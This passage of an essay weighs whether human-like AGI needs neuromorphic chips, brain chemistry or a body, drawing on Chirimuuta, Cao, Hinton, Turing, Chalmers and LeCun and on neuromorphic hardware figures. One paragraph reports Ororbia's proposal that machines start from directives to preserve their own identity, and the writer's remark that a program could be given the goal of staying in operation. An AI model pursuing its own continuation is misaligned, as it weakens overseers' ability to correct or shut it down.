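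Chirimuuta claims that no description of the brain is both simple enough to run and complete enough to reproduce its abilities. Today's neural networks, including spiking ones, run in silicon, but each reproduces only a few abilities of the brain area it models. For instance, they learn at very different rates from animals, which she attributes to the chemistry they omit. A description of every relevant molecule might account for all of a brain's abilities, but it would be impractical to run.

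### The resource argument

She expects this because brains had to use resources sparingly. She starts with a simple example of sending signals with a forearm. In a digital code the arm is either up or down, so it carries one bit. In an analogue code each distinguishable angle can mean something different. If an observer can tell 32 angles apart, one arm carries five bits, which would take five arms in the digital code.

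The analogue code is more vulnerable to noise, since a slight tremor can turn one angle into its neighbour. It is also harder to make precise, because each extra bit doubles the number of angles the observer has to tell apart, whereas the digital code needs only one more arm. Twenty bits from a single arm would take over a million distinguishable angles. Chirimuuta cites a 1998 comparison by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who found that analogue systems can use far less energy and far fewer components than digital ones but cope less well with noise.

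The economical code is also hard to transfer to other materials. A code that uses the angles of an elbow won't work with a candle or a flag. In *The case against medium independence* (2024), an earlier post, Chirimuuta makes the same point with a flock of sheep whose positions on a hillside carry information. The shepherd could build paths with electric fences to force the sheep to stand where the code requires. Any object that could sit on a path would then work as well as a sheep, but the fences take material and power, and the code doesn't use anything specific to sheep or the hill. A code based on what the sheep already do would take fewer resources.

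Chirimuuta thinks brains are the kind of system that economises on resources. Neurons take a lot of energy and material to build and maintain, and the human brain accounts for about a fifth of the body's resting metabolism. Large nervous systems still help animals survive, so natural selection would have favoured brains that got more signalling out of the same cells and food. Brains can do this with the fewest extra resources by using processes that cells already carry out. The neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, whom she cites, argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, and that electrical pulses, which use more, carry fast, precisely timed messages over long distances.

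Chirimuuta thinks evolved brains could not have been so wasteful as to use only a few of a cell's properties for thinking. She concludes that a great many physical details contribute to cognition, so a description that omits them will also miss some of the brain's abilities.

Computers are designed in the opposite way to brains. Engineers spend money to keep most of a chip's physical properties from affecting its calculations, for example by running fans so that heat doesn't disturb the voltages that stand for 0 and 1. This makes the computer programmable and lets the same software run on other hardware. Brains evolved without needing to be programmable or to run the same software as other brains.

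### The chemistry that spiking chips leave out

Neuromorphic engineers usually copy the brain's electrical pulses. But when a pulse reaches the end of a nerve fibre, it usually releases a chemical, a neurotransmitter, which acts on the next cell. Many materials can carry a voltage, whereas a neurotransmitter's action on a cell depends on the shapes of particular molecules.

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) gives the fullest account of this chemistry in the debate. Cao argues that the brain's signalling cannot be separated from its metabolism because the two evolved together. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between neurons. Nitric oxide spreads through brain tissue without needing a synapse. Astrocytes, cells that engineers seldom model because they do not fire pulses, help to regulate synapses. In fruit flies, they also directly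 control some behaviour, including startle responses.

Chirimuuta draws particularly on Cao's point that each neuron carries a whole set of chemical sensors, which she sees no efficient way to reproduce without the original chemistry. Computers can simulate such processes, but Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing.

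It is unclear how much of this chemistry is part of thinking and how much merely keeps the cells alive. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, notes that nobody has shown that neurotransmitters cannot carry the brain's computations, and promises evidence that some do. If they do, then either some thinking is not computation, or the brain does not compute in the way existing theories describe, or some computation depends on its material. Any of these would weaken the view that engineers need to copy only the pulses.

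In 2022, the philosopher Paul Thagard reached a similar conclusion with an argument based on energy. He argued that real information processing uses energy, and that how a system uses energy depends on its material, so information processing depends on material too. He acknowledged that this is not a strict proof, because dependence does not always carry over from one step to the next. Part of his evidence was that neuromorphic chips use less energy than ordinary computers. This is weak evidence about materials, because most neuromorphic chips are made of the same silicon as ordinary chips and save energy through their design.

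### Which kind of AGI this rules out

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI is not feasible on digital hardware. By her definition, such a system must have the full set of integrated human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and must get them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She rejects the idea that larger neural networks will eventually match the brain's complexity, because they model only its electrical signalling, a tiny part of what matters.

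Chirimuuta thinks neuromorphic chips share this fault, since their designers mostly copy the pulses and leave out the chemistry. Some engineers have tried materials closer to living tissue, such as membranes containing structures like ion channels, the pores through which neurons pass charged particles. She expects these materials to make computers more efficient, but believes the only feasible path to human-like AGI is through synthetic biology and artificial life, which she considers technically unrealistic for now. Companies have begun to put living neurons in server racks, but *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) judges that neuromorphic hardware is still ahead of living tissue in scale and robustness.

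Chirimuuta also concedes that artificial networks may develop, or may already have, "an alien form of information processing" that people may wish to call intelligence. Her argument therefore leaves open the possibility that machines with methods quite unlike the brain's could reach AGI in the cognitive sense.

Cao argues that the process of solving a problem may need a particular kind of machinery, even though its output can take many forms. This is a reply to an argument people sometimes make, that problem solving can't depend on its material because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it. The reply is good if the question is whether a machine thinks as people do, but tests of AGI in the cognitive sense mostly judge outputs.

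AGI that covers the full range of human abilities is a harder case for silicon, because those abilities include the quick learning and physical adaptability that Chirimuuta attributes partly to chemistry. But her argument applies directly only to machines that get these abilities by copying the brain.

### How strong the argument is

The philosopher Zoe Drayson argued in 2025 that objections from brain chemistry misunderstand medium independence. The properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information, but a computation is the carrying out of a formal procedure, which can be described without reference to neurons. Piccinini argues that the rate and timing of pulses work in much the same way throughout the nervous system, whether the stimulus is a sound or a touch, and that a silicon circuit could produce the same patterns. He and Neal Anderson also cite artificial networks that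 model the visual system with some success.

Chirimuuta replies that people built digital computers to carry out formal procedures, whereas nobody built brains for that purpose. She also thinks her opponents confuse two meanings of "abstract", a distinction she takes from Williams (2025), *Two senses of medium independence*. The rules of chess are abstract because they define the game whatever the pieces are made of, while a road map is abstract because it leaves out most of the landscape. Neuroscientists' models are like the road map, so running one in silicon does not show that the brain itself follows a formal procedure that silicon could also follow.

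Drayson could be right about what computation is even if a silicon brain needed, in Chirimuuta's phrase, "a data centre the size of Asia". Chirimuuta is therefore right to ask about feasibility, though her answer is less secure.

The resource argument explains how brains work so efficiently, but the most efficient way to do something is seldom the only way. Multiplying two long numbers in your head may well depend on neurotransmitters, nitric oxide and astrocytes, but a pocket calculator does it better without them. Chirimuuta could answer that arithmetic is a formal task that people invented, unlike most of what brains do. But artificial networks also do fairly well at recognising objects, which animals did long before arithmetic. Cao accepts such successes and is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities in other materials, but has doubts about reproducing the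 whole collection of mental states that a person has in ordinary life.

Datacentres can also use far more energy than animals can. A brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster may draw about two megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much. Natural selection would have worked against an animal that wasted energy, but a company can pay for the extra power. The resource argument gives good reason to think a silicon equivalent would need more resources than a brain, but to show that it isn't feasible, Chirimuuta has to show that the extra demand would be prohibitive.

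Chirimuuta is also on weak ground when she infers from brains not being very wasteful that no simple description of a brain is good enough. She claims only that brains could not have been enormously wasteful, not that they use resources optimally, so many physical details could still make no difference to thinking. She also acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail a model needs, and cites a 2018 simulation of part of the visual cortex in which an extremely simplified version performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

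A 2018 review by Chirimuuta, which Cao quotes, gives a further reason for doubt. Chirimuuta observed that living systems keep working in the same way through constant small disturbances, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. She wrote that scientists need descriptions at a middle level, above individual cells, to see the stable pattern. If such a description accounted for all the brain's abilities, it might be simple enough to run in silicon. Cao is less confident that one exists. The resource argument makes it less likely, but neuroscientists will have to try to write such a description to find out.

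Finally, Chirimuuta says it is possible to estimate how much computing a model of a neural circuit would need if it included chemical as well as electrical signalling, but she gives no estimate. She grants that without one nobody can tell whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or an impossibility on a cosmic scale, or whether analogue or quantum computers might get round it. If a silicon brain needed a thousand times too much energy, better chips might solve the problem, but if it needed a billion billion times too much, they almost certainly wouldn't.

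The review *Beyond Silicon* (2026) takes a position between Piccinini's and Chirimuuta's. It concludes that neural computation can arise in any physical system with rich nonlinear behaviour, weighted interactions between its parts and a way to adapt, but that systems are most efficient when the computation matches what the material does naturally. On this view, the material affects how efficiently a machine can be intelligent, and perhaps which design is best, but not whether it can be intelligent. I find this the most plausible position on present evidence, though it explains little about consciousness.

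### Mortal computation

AI researchers have their own version of the idea that skill can depend on the material. Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022. Ordinary software is immortal in his sense because the same program or set of weights can run on any suitable machine, so it survives when one machine fails. A mortal computation depends on the quirks of one physical device, and whatever it has learned is lost when that device fails.

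Hinton considered this because digital chips need a lot of power and very precise manufacturing so that every copy behaves identically. If each device could learn to use its own quirks, engineers could switch to low-power analogue circuits and tolerate the differences between them.

A small example shows the price. Suppose two analogue devices each have to add two signals, but flaws in the circuits make some signals come through too weak and others too strong. Each device learns weights that correct for its own flaws:

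| | Input 1 arrives at | Input 2 arrives at | Weights learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 0.8 of its strength | 1.25 of its strength | 1.25 and 0.8 |
| Device B | 1.25 of its strength | 0.8 of its strength | 0.8 and 1.25 |

Both devices now add correctly, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But if an engineer copies A's weights into B, B computes 1.56 × input 1 + 0.64 × input 2. Averaging the two sets of weights doesn't help, because every weight becomes 1.025 and A then computes 0.82 × input 1 + 1.28 × input 2.

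An engineer could measure and correct four flaws, but a large network has vastly more. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), analogue devices vary, store weights imprecisely and may drift over time, so engineers must train or at least fine-tune a network on the particular system that will run it. The energy saving can also disappear when signals leave the analogue circuits, because converting them to digital form may use more energy than the analogue calculation. This is a particular problem for a datacentre in which thousands of chips exchange digital messages.

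One analogue device can still teach another to imitate its outputs, but Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process" in the abstract published with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Digital systems can share what they learn much faster, because thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains from what the others learned. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge.

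Alexander Ororbia, a computer scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same idea. In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Ororbia and Friston call mortal computation a crucial pathway to AGI and suggest that researchers may have to abandon immortal computation. They argue this partly on the basis of energy use. They report that moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself, and they recommend computing inside the memory. But digital neuromorphic chips already avoid most of this data movement, and engineers can still copy their weights exactly, so saving this energy does not require mortal computation.

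Ororbia also argues, in his statement for Fellous and colleagues, that intelligent behaviour is inseparable from persisting in an environment that could end it. He wants engineers to design hardware and software together, starting from basic directives such as preserving the system's own identity. He expects this to produce machines with a sense of agency and their own reasons for acting. Living things do work this way, but engineers could also give a copyable program the goal of staying in operation, and Ororbia does not show that only an uncopyable agent can care whether it continues. His proposal combines the argument from material with the argument for a body, since he and Friston treat a mortal computer's physical form as part of its thinking.

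Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, finds two ways to read Hinton's idea of mortal computation. It might be an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows. A digital machine could then in principle do the same thing, and the advantage of analogue hardware would be that it is cheaper. Or it might use physical properties that no standard digital computation captures. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation at all, and if some conscious animals cannot run programs, then consciousness must be mortal computation. He allows that ordinary computers might still be able to realise it. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, likewise thinks that replicating people would take new computing paradigms, partly because neurons do more than transistors. Neither argument shows that a machine needs physical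 properties beyond digital computation to match people at mental work.

Most large neuromorphic systems are digital, so the networks they run are immortal, meaning they can be copied to other chips. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), researchers usually train large spiking networks on GPUs and then transfer them to neuromorphic chips. Some chips, such as Intel's Loihi, can also learn by local rules as they run. But the same paper finds no learning rule suited to neuromorphic hardware that rivals backpropagation in deep networks. A datacentre of analogue chips that learned for themselves would therefore lack both the best training method known and the ability to pool what thousands of copies had learned.

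## The case that neither the chip nor the missing body is the bottleneck

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing considered both a machine with a body and a machine made like a brain. He wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to replace a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain, which might stay in one place and control the body from a distance. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, where Turing expected it to seriously endanger ordinary citizens, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but "altogether too slow and impracticable".

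Turing proposed seeing what a brain could do more or less without a body, with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. He suggested five fields for it: games such as chess, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought games and cryptography suited it best because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning languages would be the most impressive, but he thought it depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. He was wrong about that, since language models became fluent by training on text, without a body. But he left out the body for practical reasons, so people who think a body is the surest route to intelligence can still cite him.

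Turing saw little point in imitating nerves. Engineers could build fairly accurate electrical models of them, he wrote, but it would be like working on "cars which walked on legs" when wheels were available. He thought ordinary electronic circuits already had the essential properties of nerves, because they could transmit and store information. Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he designed the Turing test so that the body would not count. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions", or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

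### Why one chip can stand in for another

Turing showed in 1936 that a single general-purpose machine can carry out any step-by-step computation, if it has the instructions and enough time and memory. Digital neuromorphic chips and conventional computers can therefore perform the same computations.

A conventional computer can imitate a spiking chip by applying the leaky integrate-and-fire rule to one neuron at a time, delivering the pulses and then starting on the next time step. If it rounds numbers the same way as the chip, it produces exactly the same pulses. IBM's engineers checked one of their early neuromorphic chips against such a simulation, and the pulses matched.

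Going the other way takes a little more construction. Take spiking neurons with a threshold of 1 that forget everything between steps:

- A neuron with two inputs of 0.5 fires only if both arrive, so it computes AND.
- A neuron with two inputs of 1 fires if either arrives, so it computes OR.
- A neuron with a constant input of 1 and a second connection of −1 fires unless a pulse arrives on the second connection, so it computes NOT.
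- A neuron that sends its own pulse back to itself with a weight of 1 keeps firing once it has started, until a pulse of −1 stops it, so it stores one bit.

Engineers can build any digital processor from spiking neurons, so enough of these neurons could compute anything a GPU can, though this would be a very impractical way to use them.

The type of chip can change a system's speed and running cost, but it cannot by itself add or remove knowledge of the world. Suppose a neuromorphic datacentre reached AGI. An engineer could copy its network onto conventional machines, which would give the same answers to the same inputs, but more slowly and using more electricity. Any knowledge the system had of eggs or gravity would be in the numbers the engineer copied, and conventional machines could have learned those numbers from the same data with the same learning rule. Likewise, moving a network from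 GPUs to spiking chips would not give it knowledge of eggs that it lacked before.

The argument covers only what a system can do. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on particular physical processes can accept it and still deny that the copy feels anything.

### Where the substitution argument stops

The argument is weaker for analogue chips. A voltage can take any value within a range, so a digital computer can only approximate it. Real circuits are noisy, though, and if the simulation's errors are well below the noise, it will differ from the circuit about as much as two runs of the circuit differ from each other. But an engineer must know the circuit's properties to simulate it, and these are hard to measure in a large device that has learned to exploit its own physical quirks, as Hinton's mortal computers would.

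Speed can also determine whether a system works. A simulation that runs a hundred times too slowly can still play untimed chess, but a walking robot that has to correct its balance within 20 milliseconds will fall over if its computer takes two seconds.

In Physics World's *Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI* (2022), Giacomo Indiveri, who directs the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, recommends neuromorphic chips for devices such as a wristband that raises an alert when a medical signal looks wrong and a camera that notices when somebody has fallen at home. He says that the chips' artificial neurons can be ready to fire within a few microseconds, and that circuits mixing analogue and digital parts have run on microwatts. Both devices are in contact with the world. A datacentre without a body has fewer tasks that need a fast response, so the chips' quick reactions probably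 matter least there.

The extra computation needed to imitate another machine is the most serious limit. A computation that takes a day on one machine would take more than 2,700 years on another that runs it a million times more slowly. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives a real example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, needed a 3-gigahertz PC to run it at full speed, a thousand times the console's own speed of about 3 megahertz. But PCs running at 25 megahertz had managed good-enough copies in the 1990s.

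The resources needed to build a substitute for the brain therefore depend on how much of the brain it has to preserve. If a mind needs only the brain's algorithm, a substitute might need few resources. If it needs most of the brain's chemistry, as Chirimuuta thinks, a substitute might need too many to be practical, even though it is possible in principle.

Hardware efficiency also affects what researchers discover. LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced research on neural networks. Jason Eshraghian, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, complains in his statement for Fellous and colleagues that brilliant ideas from neuroscience get lost because they don't suit GPUs. A GPU could run them, but researchers tend to abandon an idea if every experiment takes months.

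The best remaining reason to think that neuromorphic chips might matter for AGI is probably that they could lead somebody to a learning method GPU users would never have tried. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. If somebody found one, it would be a discovery about algorithms, and engineers could then look for an efficient way to run the method on other hardware.

### Chalmers on thinking without senses

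The substitution argument leaves open whether a mind needs a body. Chalmers (2024) addresses that question in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* by examining the sense-thought thesis, the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He counts the body's sense of its own position and condition as sensing, and says his arguments work equally well if the thesis also covers movement. He mainly asks whether the thesis holds for every possible thinker, because a version that held only for humans would have no implications for AI.

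Chalmers imagines what he calls a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It resembles the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would be certain of his own existence without being aware that he had a body. The floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers also imagines an AI system with no inputs at all. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

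Such a system is conceivable, and Chalmers argues that we should therefore accept that it is possible unless we find something that rules it out. The condition is needed because people who knew no chemistry could conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, and chemistry later gave us reason to think that impossible. Thinking might likewise turn out to have a hidden essence that involves a body.

Chalmers looks for such an essence in several theories of mind, separating a weak version of each from a strong one. On the embodied view, bodily processes are part of some thinking in the weak version and all thinking in the strong one. The enactive versions are the same, with movement in place of bodily processes. He finds the weak versions much more plausible, and only the strong ones would rule out a pure thinker. The concept of red may well be partly sensory, but he reads the psychological evidence as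 strongly favouring non-sensory representations in abstract areas such as mathematics. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a psychologist who traces all human concepts to the senses, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.

A pure thinker would still have a limited mind. Chalmers compares it with a thinker that can also receive and produce language, which is much closer to a language model:

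| Ideas | Thinker with no inputs | Thinker with language only |
|---|---|---|
| Two, plus, therefore | Yes | Yes |
| I, think, cause | Yes | Yes |
| Water, Barack Obama | Only by description, such as "the stuff with these properties" | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
| Red, loud, painful | Only their abstract structure | Can discuss them well, without full understanding |
| Walking, dancing | Theory at most | Theory at most |

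Language makes a difference in the third row because words have a history. People's use of the name "Obama" traces back to Obama himself, so a reader who has never met him can still use it to refer to him, as we all do with historical figures. Chalmers thinks a machine could do the same.

Chalmers concedes that he knows of no human who has had no working senses from birth, including bodily ones, and he considers it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think, given ordinary biology and today's medicine. This doesn't contradict his argument, which is about what is possible for any thinker. But he argues only that a finished thinker could lack senses, and a developer who wants to build AGI also needs to know how a system could become a thinker without them. Language models get around this problem by learning from text written by people who have senses, which Chalmers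 acknowledges gives the models an indirect sort of sensory grounding.

He also argues that text could substitute for images, much as one chip can substitute for another. Suppose developers described all of one model's training images completely in text and trained another model on the descriptions. If both models were powerful enough, he would expect them to do equally well on written tasks, because they would have the same information. He points out that the text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4 got very similar scores on standardised tests.

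In practice, written descriptions leave out some of what a camera records. A camera or a hand is useful partly because it collects facts that nobody has put into words. On this argument, the body is one possible source of data, and AGI needs it only if other sources can't supply enough.

Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview and does not claim that language models think, but he shifts the burden of proof to those who say that thought requires a body. They have to name the part of thinking that a bodiless system could not have, and explain why the system would need that part for mathematics as well as for physical skills such as dancing.

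### Learning from the world on ordinary chips

Some researchers, of whom LeCun is the best known, reject brain-like hardware but still think that AI has to learn from the world. When he was chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun told Physics World that he was "interested, but I am sceptical" about neuromorphic computing. He thought that neural networks on standard chips were the best route to better AI, and that analogue technology had fundamental disadvantages for large networks. He said the brain might have a good reason to use spikes that doesn't apply to electronics. He also expected machines to learn how the world works by watching videos.

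In March 2022 he and Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, debated two neuromorphic engineers, Kwabena Boahen of Stanford and Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins. Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?* reports Dally's objection that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers. Eight binary digits can distinguish 256 values, but a neuron that signals a value by how many times it fires may need 255 pulses to do the same.

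Etienne-Cummings had pointed out that the information lies in the intervals between spikes. This answers part of the objection, since two spikes are enough if the interval between them encodes the value. But distinguishing 256 intervals can mean waiting 256 time steps for the second spike, so the code uses less energy but takes longer.

LeCun suggested neuromorphic chips might serve as accelerators for particular jobs, such as running augmented-reality glasses. During the debate, the share of the audience who thought neuromorphic systems were the future of high-performance computing rose from 46% to 56%. A neuromorphic computing journal sponsored the debate, so the audience may have favored the technology from the start.

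LeCun still thinks the trouble with current AI is what it learns and how. At a conference in June 2026 he said that improving language models was "kind of a slow way" to reach human-level AI, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models that learn from cameras, robots and other sensors, and Nvidia is among the investors. It is evidently possible to believe that AI needs far more contact with the world and still be content with GPUs.

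Tobi Delbruck's scepticism carries more weight in one respect, because neuromorphic engineering is his own field. He leads a group at ETH Zurich that builds neuromorphic sensors, and he helps to run the field's long-standing workshop in Telluride, Colorado. In his statement for Fellous and colleagues, he writes that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". Digital circuits kept getting smaller and cheaper, and engineers could design and manufacture very complex ones. He now sees a place for mixed-signal circuits mainly in sensors, and he expects ordinary phones, wearable devices and robots to adopt the principle of computing only when there is something to compute.

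Delbruck doesn't believe in bodiless AI either. He notes that decades after the first robots, the most capable one a household can buy is a "rather dumb" vacuum cleaner. He wants to use phone processors as robot brains and have fleets of robots learn continuously from experience.

Some practical details in the same report support his view of the hardware. Today's neuromorphic accelerators usually store their weights in SRAM, fast memory built into the chip. SRAM costs more than 20 times as much per bit as DRAM, the main memory in ordinary computers, so storing a model with billions of weights is expensive. But DRAM works best when the chip reads it in a predictable order, and spikes arrive unpredictably. The report's engineering group thinks that updating a network one layer at a time, as GPUs do, may continue to be the best compromise, and also suggests letting each spike carry several bits.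 Both ideas would make neuromorphic chips more like conventional ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* calls the early spiking chips "something of a solution looking for a problem".

### Algorithms, data and scale

Rich Sutton gave the best-known argument for scale in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of growing computing power had beaten methods that build in researchers' ideas about how people think, including in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Copying the brain's circuits could easily become another example of building in too much. However, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, does want machines to learn from their own experience, so his lesson doesn't imply that learning from text is enough.

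In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured what scale achieves. They found that a language model's error in predicting new text fell smoothly as its developers spent more computing power on training, roughly according to this rule:

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times the computing power reduces the error by about 11% (a factor of 10^−0.05), and a thousand times reduces it by about 29%. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data they used. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed one with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens.

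The rule gives an idea of what a better chip would be worth. If electricity is the limit and a neuromorphic chip uses a tenth as much of it, a company can train with ten times the computing power and cut the error by about 11%. That cut might be worth a great deal of money, because small reductions in error can bring useful new abilities. But a GPU that was ten times as efficient would bring the same benefit, since the rule doesn't depend on whether a chip resembles a brain.

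Even people who stress hardware tend to mean the amount of computing it provides. Nvidia's Dally argued that hardware design, not algorithms, would bring the next breakthrough, since many of the algorithms behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, according to MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019). Nvidia has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells the hardware, but the history supports him.

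Advocates of scale disagree with LeCun about how far current methods can go. In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun called language models a dead end for reaching human-like intelligence, while Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended the potential of the current architecture.

Byrnes thinks the main thing missing is a better algorithm. He compares a brain and a computer to two processors with different instruction sets, which can run the same program once somebody has translated it, though one may suit the program much better. A close copy of the brain might also include features that a machine doesn't need. For example, Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for slow nerve signals, and electronic signals travel far faster. He estimated a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC could run a human-level AGI once people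 knew how to build it.

He also estimates that brains need about ten million times less computing to train than language models do, relative to the computing needed to run each. He has no good explanation for the difference. It suggests that people learn by a much more efficient method than the one AI companies use, though some of the learning may have happened in advance, through evolution.

In January 2023, Byrnes was quite confident that building an AGI able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann would require important new ideas, but he thought a very large language model with some additions might pass easier tests of AGI. Language models' progress in mathematics since then has made the brute-force approach look stronger.

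### The reply from the embodiment side

The best reply is that AI needs a body because data and algorithms are the bottleneck. Joe Paton does not believe that larger and better datasets will be enough on their own. In his statement for Fellous and colleagues, he proposes training systems under the demands that animals faced. They would have to control a body in real time, learn from few examples and cope with unfamiliar situations, all on a limited supply of energy. He accepts that the result might lack a language model's encyclopaedic knowledge and might instead be a robot that can separate an egg or help a frail person to stand.

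Those examples matter most if AGI has to cover the full human range. For AGI in the cognitive sense, the important item on Paton's list is learning from few examples. A new employee can pick up an office's unwritten procedures in a few weeks, and nobody has a million recorded examples of those procedures to train a model on. A system that cannot learn this way will fall short of people at ordinary mental work, however much text it was trained on. Advocates of scale therefore have to show either that general training lets a model learn new things quickly or that developers can add the ability some other way.

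It is less clear that the ability comes from having a body. The workshop report suggests that infants learn language from limited data partly because they have bodies and other people to interact with. Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, emphasises structure instead, arguing that language models need so much data and computing because they start from a generic design, whereas evolution has given animal brains a specialised one. If he is right, engineers might get much of the benefit without a body by building in a better starting structure, though Sutton would probably warn them against building in too much.

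Minai also thinks that general intelligence requires a persistent identity, goals of its own, emotions and lifelong learning. Current language models meet few of these requirements. But he says that an agent's presence in the world could be "physical or virtual", so even on his account a datacentre might run both the agent's mind and the world it inhabits.

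## What networked neuromorphic chips can run today

If the type of chip matters mainly because it affects speed and cost, a lot depends on how large neuromorphic machines are, how much power they use and what people have run on them.

### The largest machines

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven that holds 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips. It went to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and according to Intel has about as many neurons as an owl's brain. In 2025 Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, which links 960 of the university's own Darwin3 chips and has nearly as many neurons as a macaque. The university's announcement gives the machine's neuron count and power use, and insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) also gives the number of synapses, the connections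 between neurons.

| Machine | Chips | Capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses | at most 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | over 2 billion neurons, over 100 billion synapses | about 2,000 watts |
| IBM NorthPole rack | 288 | 64.5 gigabytes of on-chip memory | about 30,000 watts |

The NorthPole figures come from *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025). NorthPole has no spiking neurons, so memory is a better measure of its size than neuron count.

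The networks people actually run on neuromorphic machines are often much smaller than the published capacities. The SpiNNaker machine in Manchester could emulate roughly 1 billion neurons and 1 trillion synapses, according to *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024), but Kudithipudi and colleagues list 235 million neurons as the most anyone had implemented on it. Its successor at the Technical University of Dresden has about 35,000 SpiNNaker 2 chips with a total of 5 million cores in eight racks, but according to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), engineers are still developing the software for using it at large scale.

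Intel reports that Hala Point can exceed 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. Its engineers measured this by feeding random noise to a network of 14,784 identical layers, pruned to about one connection in ten, with about a tenth of the neurons active. Intel also reports 20 quadrillion operations per second but only about 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, so the larger number presumably includes multiplications that the sparse network skips. The test shows how much work the machine can avoid on a network that suits it, but not how efficiently it does anything useful.

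### How many would match a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of its synapses run from 100 trillion to a quadrillion, a range that Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, uses to compare brains with AI hardware. Dividing by Hala Point's capacity gives very different answers for neurons and synapses:

| To hold | Hala Points needed | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons | 75 | 0.2 megawatts |
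| 100 trillion synapses | about 780 | 2 megawatts |
| 1 quadrillion synapses | about 7,800 | 20 megawatts |

Even the middle row's 2 megawatts is 100,000 times the roughly 20 watts a brain uses. Comparing power alone somewhat understates the chips' efficiency, because Intel reports that a full Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times faster than a brain does. If 780 linked machines could keep up that speed, they would use about 5,000 times as much energy as a brain for each second of simulated activity. Two megawatts is not much by the standards of AI companies, and the machines would fit in about 112 standard racks.

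The table probably overstates Hala Point's capacity in another way. Each core of a Loihi 2 chip has 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*). Hala Point's 140,544 cores therefore have about 18 gigabytes in total, which can hold 128 billion synapses only if each takes little more than one bit. One bit can distinguish two strengths. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits for a real synapse, so 100 trillion synapses would need 59 terabytes. Storing that would take roughly 3,200 Hala Points and more than 8 megawatts, and a quadrillion synapses would take ten times as much of both.

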